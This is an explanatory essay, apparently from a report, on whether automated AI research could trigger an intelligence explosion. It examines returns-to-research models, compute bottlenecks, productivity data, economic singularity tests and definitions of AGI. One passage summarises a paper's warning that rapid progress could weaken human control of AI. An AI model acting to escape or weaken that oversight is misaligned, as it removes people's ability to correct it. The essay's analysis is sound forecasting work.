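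OpenAI's own data, which showed only a small acceleration, are the best available check on METR's preferred explanation. OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily, so if heavy use were enough to double progress, their models should show a much larger acceleration. This doesn't refute METR's explanation, because Anthropic may have stronger internal models or use them better. But OpenAI's result and the drop to 1.4 when other companies' models are included together make a slow baseline at Anthropic more likely.

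Naam points out that AI handles much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than time horizons suggest. This is a strong objection to forecasting autonomous research from those horizons. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate, because a researcher could speed up a lot by giving AI fifty tasks a day, even if all of them were short. Naam also rescaled Mythos Preview's score to match Epoch's public index and found a less impressive jump. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that he used Claude Opus for the conversion and that it might have made mistakes.

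### Engineering without good research

AI agents have become very good at repeating existing research. In one test that Anthropic describes, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. The agent doesn't have to choose a question or decide whether an answer is interesting, and the paper already shows the correct results.

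Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a more open task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They took research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 investigate them. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

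Two cases can't establish a success rate, and people who have written their own paper on a question may judge a different approach harshly. Stronger models have also appeared since. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure in public models. But the agents' failure fits what METR heard from Anthropic's staff. An agent can save experts weeks of programming even if they would reject its papers, and they can use that time to test more of their own ideas.

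## Could automated research cause an intelligence explosion?

METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. An intelligence explosion would require this faster research to produce AI that speeds up research again, each time by enough to outweigh whatever makes further progress harder.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's few sentences into an explicit argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at human level and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

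1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualifies these claims with "absent defeaters", meaning that they hold unless a disaster, deliberate choice or other obstacle intervenes. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. But "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone could accept the whole argument and still reject every forecast for 2027.

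The second premise is plausible if people build AI by a method they can extend, such as training on more computers. The third depends on the stronger assumption that a gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without this assumption, the gains could shrink to nothing over successive machines, as they could in Good's argument.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions with too little support, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom answers the case for scepticism. This is a fair criticism of Chalmers, who had no measurements of how machines improve machines. Later researchers have replaced his assumption with a quantity they can at least try to estimate.

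### The returns model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what happens once AI can do all the research at an AI company. In the simplest version of their model, the number of computers stays fixed and only the software improves. Software that is twice as good lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers.

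Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input means all the research done so far, not the amount done in a year. The effect of *r* on the pace follows in three steps:

1. One doubling of software requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before.
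2. Each doubling of software also doubles the research effort, which halves the time a given amount of research takes.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

When *r* is 1, the extra researchers offset the extra difficulty and the doubling time stays constant. When *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. When *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows even though AI does all the work.

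If the first doubling takes six months and *r* is 1.2, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

6 + 5.3 + 4.8 + 4.2 + ... = 6/(1 − 0.891) ≈ 55 months

(The growth equation in the first section used the letter *r* for an exponent. In this model that exponent is 2 − 1/*r*, so both versions give exponential growth when *r* is 1.)

| Software improves by a factor of | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
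|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 32 | 59 months | 30 months | 24 months |
| About 1,000 | 27 years | 5 years | 38 months |
| About 1 million | About 550 years | 10 years | 50 months |
| Infinity | Never | Never | 55 months |

With *r* at 1.2, the acceleration is slight at first. The first 32-fold improvement takes 24 months instead of 30. The software has to become a million times better for progress to be ten times as fast as at the start, and it may reach its physical limits long before that. An explosion therefore requires both an *r* above 1 and a lot of room for improvement.

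The model leaves out several things that could slow the process and some that could speed it up:

- the computers that researchers need for experiments
- tasks that AI cannot yet do
- the time that a training run takes, however many researchers are available
- limits on how many researchers can usefully work at once
- physical limits on software, which must eventually push *r* below 1
- gains in the researchers' ability, as opposed to their number
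- better chips, and the extra computers that an AI company can buy as its revenue grows

### The estimates of *r* and the September warning

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for three subfields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They compared past gains in efficiency with the growth of the research workforce, which they approximated by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are very wide:

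| 90% interval for *r* | Length of each doubling at the low end | Length of each doubling at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 to 2.71 | 3.1 times the last | 0.65 times the last |
| 0.73 to 2.09 | 1.3 times the last | 0.70 times the last |
| 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.96 times the last | 0.62 times the last |

Two of the three intervals include both a slowdown and an explosion. Even so, these estimates are the main numerical evidence in a paper Chan and colleagues published on 28 September 2026. Its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*, they wrote in a personal capacity. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is not an independent check on their model.

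Chan and colleagues first estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one test of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten, compared with the thousands AI companies employ now. The estimate depends on expert-level AI needing no more computing power to run than today's models.

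To calculate the acceleration, they use a slightly fuller version of the returns model:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is software quality and *E* is research labour, which grows in proportion to *A* once AI does all the research. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, much like Bostrom's recalcitrance. λ measures how much faster discoveries come when more researchers work at the same time, and *r* is λ/β. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of *A* takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

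The values of λ and β matter as well as their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and Chan and colleagues list this duplication among the factors that would slow an explosion. If λ is 1 and *r* keeps its average value of about 1.39, the tenfold acceleration takes 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, *r* falls to 0.99 and there is no acceleration. The second case probably underestimates the acceleration, since both values come from the same data and a lower estimate of λ would normally change the estimate of β, but the result is still sensitive to the choice of λ.

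The starting pace is also uncertain. If efficiency triples each year, as an older estimate suggests, the first doubling takes about 7.6 months and the tenfold acceleration takes almost two and a half years. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, while full automation would suddenly add millions of researchers, which could speed up research before software efficiency had doubled even once.

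Chan and colleagues discuss reasons why the true *r* could be lower or higher than the estimates. Companies were buying far more computers during the years the data cover, so some gains that look like better software may have come from more computing power, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and they rely on the number of researchers, even though one genius may contribute more than any number of mediocre researchers. Both problems could make the estimates too low.

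The paper concludes that an intelligence explosion is possible and serious enough to prepare for. It warns that rapid progress could outrun society's ability to adapt, weaken human control of AI and turn a company's or a state's small lead into a decisive one. The evidence supports that cautious conclusion but not a forecast of 17 months, because that figure assumes full automation and no other bottlenecks, and depends on the value of *r*, which is poorly known.

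### Experiments need computers

Millions of automated researchers would have many ideas to test but no more computers to test them on. Suppose a company can run 50 experiments a year, each one-tenth the size of its largest training run. Doubling the efficiency of its software would double what each experiment can do, but also what the largest run can do. If experiments must be one-tenth the size of the largest run to be informative, the company can still run only 50 a year.

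In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this constraint by using changes in the relative prices of researchers and computers to estimate how easily one could replace the other. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

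One reply is that researchers already learn a lot from small experiments. They train a series of small models, plot how performance improves with size, and extend the curve to predict a large model's performance. Automated researchers might get better at this, or find improvements that need no experiments.

But some ideas help much only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when it uses little. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that better methods multiplied efficiency by 2.5 each year for the largest models but only by 1.5 for small ones. If progress depends on scale in this way, better methods would eventually stop helping a company that didn't also get more computers.

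Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Let *T* be training compute and *A* the quality of the methods, and suppose that capability is *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. If *T* is fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing.

They also suggest that the past may be misleading because companies expected to have more computers every year, so they looked for methods that work well at large scale. A company with a fixed number of computers would look for different methods. This is plausible, but there is little evidence about how much such a search would find.

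The number of computers could also grow. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three feedback loops that could drive an explosion, only one of which is software. AI already helps to design chips, and AI-controlled robots might one day help to make them. More capable AI also brings in revenue that pays for more computers. These loops could remove the bottleneck, but building factories and data centres takes years, and local opposition can stop it. Cunningham and colleagues report that opponents in the United States blocked at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

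### Harder ideas and Chollet's environment

In many fields, the same rate of progress now takes more research labour than it once did. Chan and colleagues cite computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where the increase has been large. This is a good reason to doubt Chalmers's proportionality assumption. The returns model already includes the rising difficulty in β, so the trend is not a separate objection to that model. The model's outcome depends on whether the automated workforce grows fast enough to overcome the difficulty.

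Chan and colleagues expect that, after full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the research workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But economists have tested their equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether the equations still work when the workforce grows so quickly. Some problems also have to be solved in order, so a million researchers can't finish them a million times faster than one. Phil Trammell argued in a 2026 report for Epoch AI that this could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

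The AI researcher François Chollet, who later created the ARC tests, raised a different objection in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He wrote that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, tools and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain placed in an octopus's body, for example, might not even learn to survive. He concluded that improving the brain alone would soon stop helping, because the environment would become the constraint. He also argued that scientists already use their results to improve their tools, yet science seems to progress at a steady rate while the effort put into it grows exponentially.

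Chollet's argument works well against a lone program that becomes superintelligent by thinking, but less well against an AI company, where the automated researchers have computers, data, experiments and one another's results. Their environment is also mostly digital, so they can improve much of it themselves. His example of science doesn't show what would happen if the number of scientists grew as fast as their results, which is the situation that Eth and Davidson model.

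His case is stronger for work outside the company, such as biology, where experiments are slow. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" abilities, which help improve AI, from "broad" ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. The loop depends only on the narrow abilities, so AI research could accelerate for years without producing superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

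### The hardest tasks and the longest waits

A process can go no faster than its slowest necessary part. Suppose that building a model has two stages, each requiring 50 units of computing power, and AI learns to do one stage with almost none. The total falls from 100 units to about 50, so efficiency roughly doubles, then stops improving until someone improves the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and expect AI to cause several. Observers might be unable to tell an early growth spurt from the start of an explosion.

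Good judgement about which research to do may be one of the hard parts of automating research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported after a workshop in July 2025 that some observers expected full automation, while others saw AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Later evidence gives some support to the first group. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. Choosing well between options is useful, but it is easier than thinking of the right question. An automated research system has also written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

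Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues (2026) showed that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. If AI takes over each remaining task soon after that task becomes the bottleneck, no single task holds up progress for long. But there are no good data on which tasks will remain or for how long, so it is hard to judge from this result how likely an explosion is.

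Automation is less able to shorten the wait for training runs, the largest of which can take three months or more. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4, the third 2.6 and the ninth about two weeks. From the third onwards, each doubling takes less time than one of these runs, so automated researchers could not keep up this pace if they trained each new model from scratch, as developers do now.

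Ord makes the same point mathematically. He calls the time the feedback loop takes to run once the *generation time*. If it stays at three months, the loop runs four times a year, and capability remains finite at every date, however large the gain from each run. Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be extremely fast without that shrinkage, so Ord's argument weighs more against a mathematical singularity than against years of progress within months.

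Companies may be able to shorten the wait for training by continuing to improve a model after its initial training, or by training more efficiently so that it reaches a given level of ability sooner. How much time either method could save is unknown. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that very fast takeoffs became less likely when the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model to require training before software improvements take effect.

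### Does the present loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if a company stopped adding people and computers today. If AI's help alone could keep progress accelerating, the loop would be self-sustaining. Their condition is that a product of three numbers exceeds 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability from better software

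They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of total research inputs. Software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability on Epoch's index, and their estimate of 6.5 for the last number means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points double the research effort, which requires each point to raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

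Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. To see whether gains are close to that, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave almost no help at the start. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain, which comes to about 9% per point. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

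By this calculation, the loop was not yet self-sustaining. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it measures only engineers' productivity, which is one part of research. More recent polls at Anthropic don't clearly change the result. Reported productivity doubled over a few months, but at its recent pace the company gains 4.5 points in only about two months.

But the 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast software has been improving:

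| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times, used by Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times, a 2026 estimate by Ho that covers more than initial training | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a 9% gain would be enough, but that row uses the old growth rate for research inputs, which is probably too low for 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in inputs lowers the return and raises the threshold again.

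The paper also estimates the gain per point in another way, which makes the threshold harder to reach. It treats an improvement in AI researchers as equivalent to running more copies of them, and older data suggest that one point of capability is worth 15% to 30% more copies. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this figure by the share of research spending that goes on running AI to get the gain in total research effort. If a point is worth 30% more copies, AI would have to account for about half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold. If it is worth 15% more, even spending the entire budget on AI would fall just short. The estimate is rough, because no company publishes its share and the data on copies come from two separate studies with different tasks, but it does show that AI can be very useful to researchers without sustaining an acceleration by itself.

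Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues relied on an earlier version of this work for their judgement about the threshold, and add that newer systems are probably approaching it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled is compatible with this, because the company is still adding people and computers, and the condition concerns what would happen if it stopped adding them.

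### Measurements that would separate the models

Much of the disagreement is over numbers that AI companies have or could collect. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring regular reports on some of them, and Cunningham and colleagues list others that companies could publish.

| Measurement | Result that favours an explosion | Result that favours a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Research output when a team gets more labour but no more computers | It rises almost in proportion | It hardly rises |
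| Size of the experiments that find useful improvements | It stays the same as training runs grow | It grows in proportion to training runs |
| Efficiency gains tested at several model sizes | They are similar at every size | They appear mainly in the largest models |
| Gain in research productivity from each new model | It rises above the threshold and stays there | It stays below, or rises briefly and falls back |
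| Parts of model-building that AI has improved | AI improves nearly all of them | AI improves a few, and the others hold up progress |
| Share of research spending that goes on people, experiments and running AI | AI takes a large and growing share and does more of the research | Experiments take most of any increase |

Randomised trials would give the clearest answers. A company could give some teams twice the labour and others twice the computing power, then compare how much each group improved its models. Hiring enough people for this would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. A similar trial could assign an older model to some teams and a newer one to others, which would measure the gain per point directly.

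The easiest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computers, and with twice of both. If they answered 1.1, 1.8 and 2 times, computers would be the main constraint and millions of automated researchers would add little. If they answered 1.8, 1.1 and 2, the returns model would be a much better guide. Managers could be wrong, as programmers were about their own speed, but their answers would still show which situation the companies believe they are in.

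## Do economic data show an approaching singularity?

If AI made research much faster, economic growth should eventually rise too. Governments publish growth figures every quarter, so some economists have restated the singularity as a claim about growth that anyone can check. An early attempt used population instead of economic output, and its deadline passed in November 2026.

### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

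Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Crowding usually slows the growth of an animal population, because more animals compete for the same food. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different. They communicate and cooperate, so a larger population gets better at keeping itself alive, and its growth rate rises with its size. On that assumption, the best fit to the estimates was

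*N* = 179 billion/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the population and *t* is the year. This is hyperbolic growth, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

For the year 2000, 26.87 years remain. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives about 26.0, and 179 billion divided by 26.0 is 6.9 billion. The same steps give the other rows.

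| Date | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 1 January 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

The formula did well for decades. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the actual population was even ahead of it in 1994, about halfway to the date. In 2000 the population was 12% below the prediction, not far outside the formula's typical error of 7%. By 2020 the prediction was more than three times the actual population. Even with the latest date within the margin of error and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives about 15 billion people in 2020, which is still far too high.

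The trend broke because richer families had fewer children. For most of history, extra output fed extra people, who then produced more output and more ideas. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula predicted 14% a year for 2020. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a way to hold the average family at just over two children, and world fertility has since fallen close to that level.

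### Roodman's 2047

David Roodman repeated the exercise with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added randomness, so that shocks such as the Black Death could have lasting effects. Starting from 2019, his model reaches infinite output in 2047 at the median, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69.

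That tiny probability assumes that the model has the right structure, and there are signs that it doesn't. When Roodman starts the simulations in 10,000 BCE, the median simulated explosion comes in 1527. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than nearly all the model's projections from earlier data, while all four data points since 1990 were low relative to its projections. If the model were right, its errors would not run in one direction for a century and then in the other.

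The world economy has recently grown far more slowly than Roodman's curve projects. The curve puts world output at $500 trillion in 2037, almost seven times its 2019 level. Reaching that level would have required growth of about 11% a year from 2019. Actual growth has been roughly 3% a year, so reaching it by 2037 would now require about 17% a year.

Roodman doesn't treat 2047 as a forecast. He points out that new technologies take time to spread, which rules out infinite output. When he adds natural resources to a related model, output explodes and then collapses as the resources run out. He concludes that the human economy is unstable over the long run and that another burst of growth is possible, most plausibly through AI.

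*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by one of his colleagues, explains why growth has not accelerated since 1880. If new ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires a steadily growing population, and acceleration requires extra output to lead to extra people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, likewise attributes the end of the acceleration to the fall in family size. AI that could do people's work might restore the link between output and the number of workers, because a richer economy could build more artificial workers. This is a good reason to take a return to accelerating growth seriously, but the date would depend on when such AI arrives, which data on past output cannot show.

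### Nordhaus's mechanism

The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asks how rapid progress in computing would have to affect the rest of the economy to produce a singularity. Such progress may not raise growth much on its own, because production also takes labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how easily computing can replace them, which economists measure by the *elasticity of substitution*. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. If companies respond by using over 10% more computing relative to labour, the elasticity is above 1, and computing takes a growing share of their spending. If the increase is under 10%, the elasticity is below 1, and further progress in computing eventually stops mattering to growth.

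Let α be capital's share of income, treating all capital as information capital for simplicity. Then

growth of output = α × (growth of capital's productivity + growth of the capital stock) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

If the two capital terms add up to 15% a year and labour doesn't grow, output grows by 4.5% a year when α is 0.3 and by 12% when it is 0.8. With an elasticity above 1, α keeps rising towards 1. The extra output also pays for more capital, so growth accelerates.

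In Nordhaus's example, the elasticity is 1.25 and capital becomes 10% more productive every year. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then rises sharply after about 70 years. Wages also rise very fast, even though capital ends up with nearly all the income. The growth rate rises exponentially, as in Kurzweil's double exponential, so output is finite at every date. Nordhaus therefore defines the singularity by a threshold, economic growth above 20% a year. In his example, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income passes 80%.

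Consumers could also speed up growth by spending more of their money on products that improve quickly, though this could not cause unbounded growth. But across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, the products whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share, which slows growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

### The six tests

Nordhaus then looked for signs of the mechanism in American data up to about 2015.

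| Test | Sign of a singularity | Result | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1 | Too close to 1 to tell | None given |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | None given |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 80% | Up about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Until about 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital compared with output | Rising faster and faster | Slowly falling since 1960 | None given |
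| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 80% | Rising, though computer equipment's share had recently fallen | More than 100 years |
| Hidden gains, tested by productivity growth outside the computing industries | Rising | No broad rise | None given |

He concluded that the singularity was not near. The two positive results are weak, as he acknowledges. Housing and measurement problems may explain part of the rise in capital's share, and he calls projecting that rise forward for decades a "primitive exercise".

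The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps the tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital, and updates them every month. The Lab dropped the elasticity because timely estimates are hard to maintain, and hidden gains because official accounts leave them out by definition. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear whether a singularity would raise or lower it. If machines needed little labour, each machine could produce more, and the ratio would fall.

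The Lab's list now has 12 indicators, including interest rates and energy use. On 1 July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong ones are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in companies' fixed assets. The Lab compares each indicator with its trend level in 2010, so one that has kept rising at its old pace can score as strong evidence. It describes both of these as continuing a historical trend, so their ratings don't mean that either has changed direction recently.

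### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Productivity has improved, but it is not accelerating sharply. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Single quarters vary a lot, and the gain over the whole year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is no faster than the average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019. The average was 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, but AI can't explain all of the improvement, because about three of the years since 2019 came before ChatGPT.

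The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, is more optimistic. He has long argued that new technologies raise productivity only after a delay, because companies first have to spend time and money reorganising around them. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in February that these gains had begun, and described a small group of users who complete tasks with AI agents in hours instead of weeks. Such users could be an early sign of wider gains, but in July his lab still saw no break in productivity growth. Kurzweil called weak productivity growth a great economic mystery in 2024, in a passage reproduced in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*.

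Capital's share of output gives a more positive result. Workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, leaving 47.0% for capital. At Nordhaus's rate of about 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would reach 80% in about 70 years, around 2096. Ten more years of data have therefore hardly changed his estimated date.

Investment has changed much more. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were likely to spend about twice that in 2026. They calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if the companies expect a possible boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. This is good evidence that the companies believe their own forecasts, but it doesn't show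 that the forecasts are right. Even after this spending, computers and similar equipment have only regained the share of business equipment that they had in the early 2000s.

Many people use AI at work, but most use it lightly. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that about 13% of working-age adults use it every day, and that it was used in 5.7% of working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. Even if AI had doubled what people got done in those hours, the result would have been a one-time rise in total output of less than 6%. Among more recent surveys, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites one in which the share of workers using AI fell and two in which it kept rising towards half.

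*AI Economic Indicators* (2026), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, finds that employment trends in jobs that AI could affect have differed only modestly from those in other jobs since ChatGPT appeared. The difference is clear only among workers aged 22 to 25, who made up 7.4% of employment in the sample. In that group, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has diverged from employment in the least exposed. Employment trends are also correlated with how much people use AI to automate tasks, but not with how much they use it to assist their own work. These correlations don't prove that AI is the cause, but the link with automation makes that more plausible.

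### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this pattern of light use and small effects to last for some time. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" even though both transformed economies over decades. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products and the spread of those products through the economy. Products can spread only as fast as people learn new skills, organisations change how they work and regulators write new rules.

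Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also expect much of people's work to shift towards instructing and supervising AI.

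The figures on working hours fit this view well. AI companies' revenue fits it less well because it has grown faster than most forecasters expected, but companies can buy a lot of AI long before they reorganise around it. The argument is also weaker for AI research than for the rest of the economy, because an AI company can change how its own researchers work without waiting for regulators or customers.

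### Why growth figures are a poor early warning

A new ability affects GDP only after someone turns it into a product and other people use that product, so weak growth can't rule out a sudden change. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $100 billion a year, roughly a third of 1% of American GDP. If that revenue doubled every year and all of it counted as extra output, it would add about 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second, 1.3 in the third and 2.6 in the fourth. Ordinary booms and recessions move growth by that much, so someone watching only GDP might notice nothing unusual until the revenue had grown sixteenfold.

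Statistical methods add to the delay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has just revised productivity growth for the second quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%, a change as large as the whole improvement since 2019. The Stanford lab averages its indicators over a year to smooth out such noise, so if growth jumped from 2% to 10% in one quarter, the average would at first rise only to 4%.

Nordhaus's tests would give decades of warning if the singularity came about as in his model, with computing gradually replacing other inputs across the whole economy. They might give almost none if it began with rapid feedback inside AI research. For example, someone might start with a 30% belief that explosive growth is five years away, and think that weak figures like today's have an 80% chance of appearing if it is and a 95% chance if it isn't coming. Seeing those figures should then lower their belief only to about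 27%.

By the same reasoning, if the figures would look much the same whether the singularity is near or far off, a single quarter of 3.6% productivity growth is weak evidence that it is near, just as slow growth is weak evidence that it is far off.

Interest rates could react sooner, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and want a higher return if they do. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates neutral evidence in June and mild evidence by July. But heavy government borrowing can also raise rates, and markets can give early warning only if investors expect the change. Most forecasters, including the best ones, have recently underestimated AI's progress, and investors may be no better at predicting it.

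## How much depends on the definition?

Nordhaus could look for a singularity in official statistics because he had set a numerical threshold, growth above 20% a year. Hardly anyone who announces or denies AGI, superintelligence or the singularity has set one, so people can agree about every test score and still reach opposite conclusions.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested a common argument against different definitions of AGI, using the same evidence from 2024 and 2025 each time. The argument is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It succeeded under a definition that requires only high scores on tasks. It failed under DeepMind's levels, a definition based on human intelligence tests, and François Chollet's definition, which concerns learning. It could not be settled under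 an economic definition, because nobody had shown how much human labour the systems could replace.

One person chose those definitions and did all the scoring, so the tally is a judgement. But the exercise exposes a weakness in the argument. Under the definition based on intelligence tests, AI has to match a "well-educated adult" in every area. In the argument, AI is compared with the same impressive adult but has to match them only on "many" tasks.

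### What each definition requires

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The natural measure is paid work, but the charter doesn't say how to count it. Suppose office work makes up 60% of all wages and 40% of all hours. A system that outperformed humans at all office work and nothing else would be AGI by wages but not by hours. The definition also requires the system to be "highly autonomous", so one that needs someone to check its work might not qualify, however good the work is.

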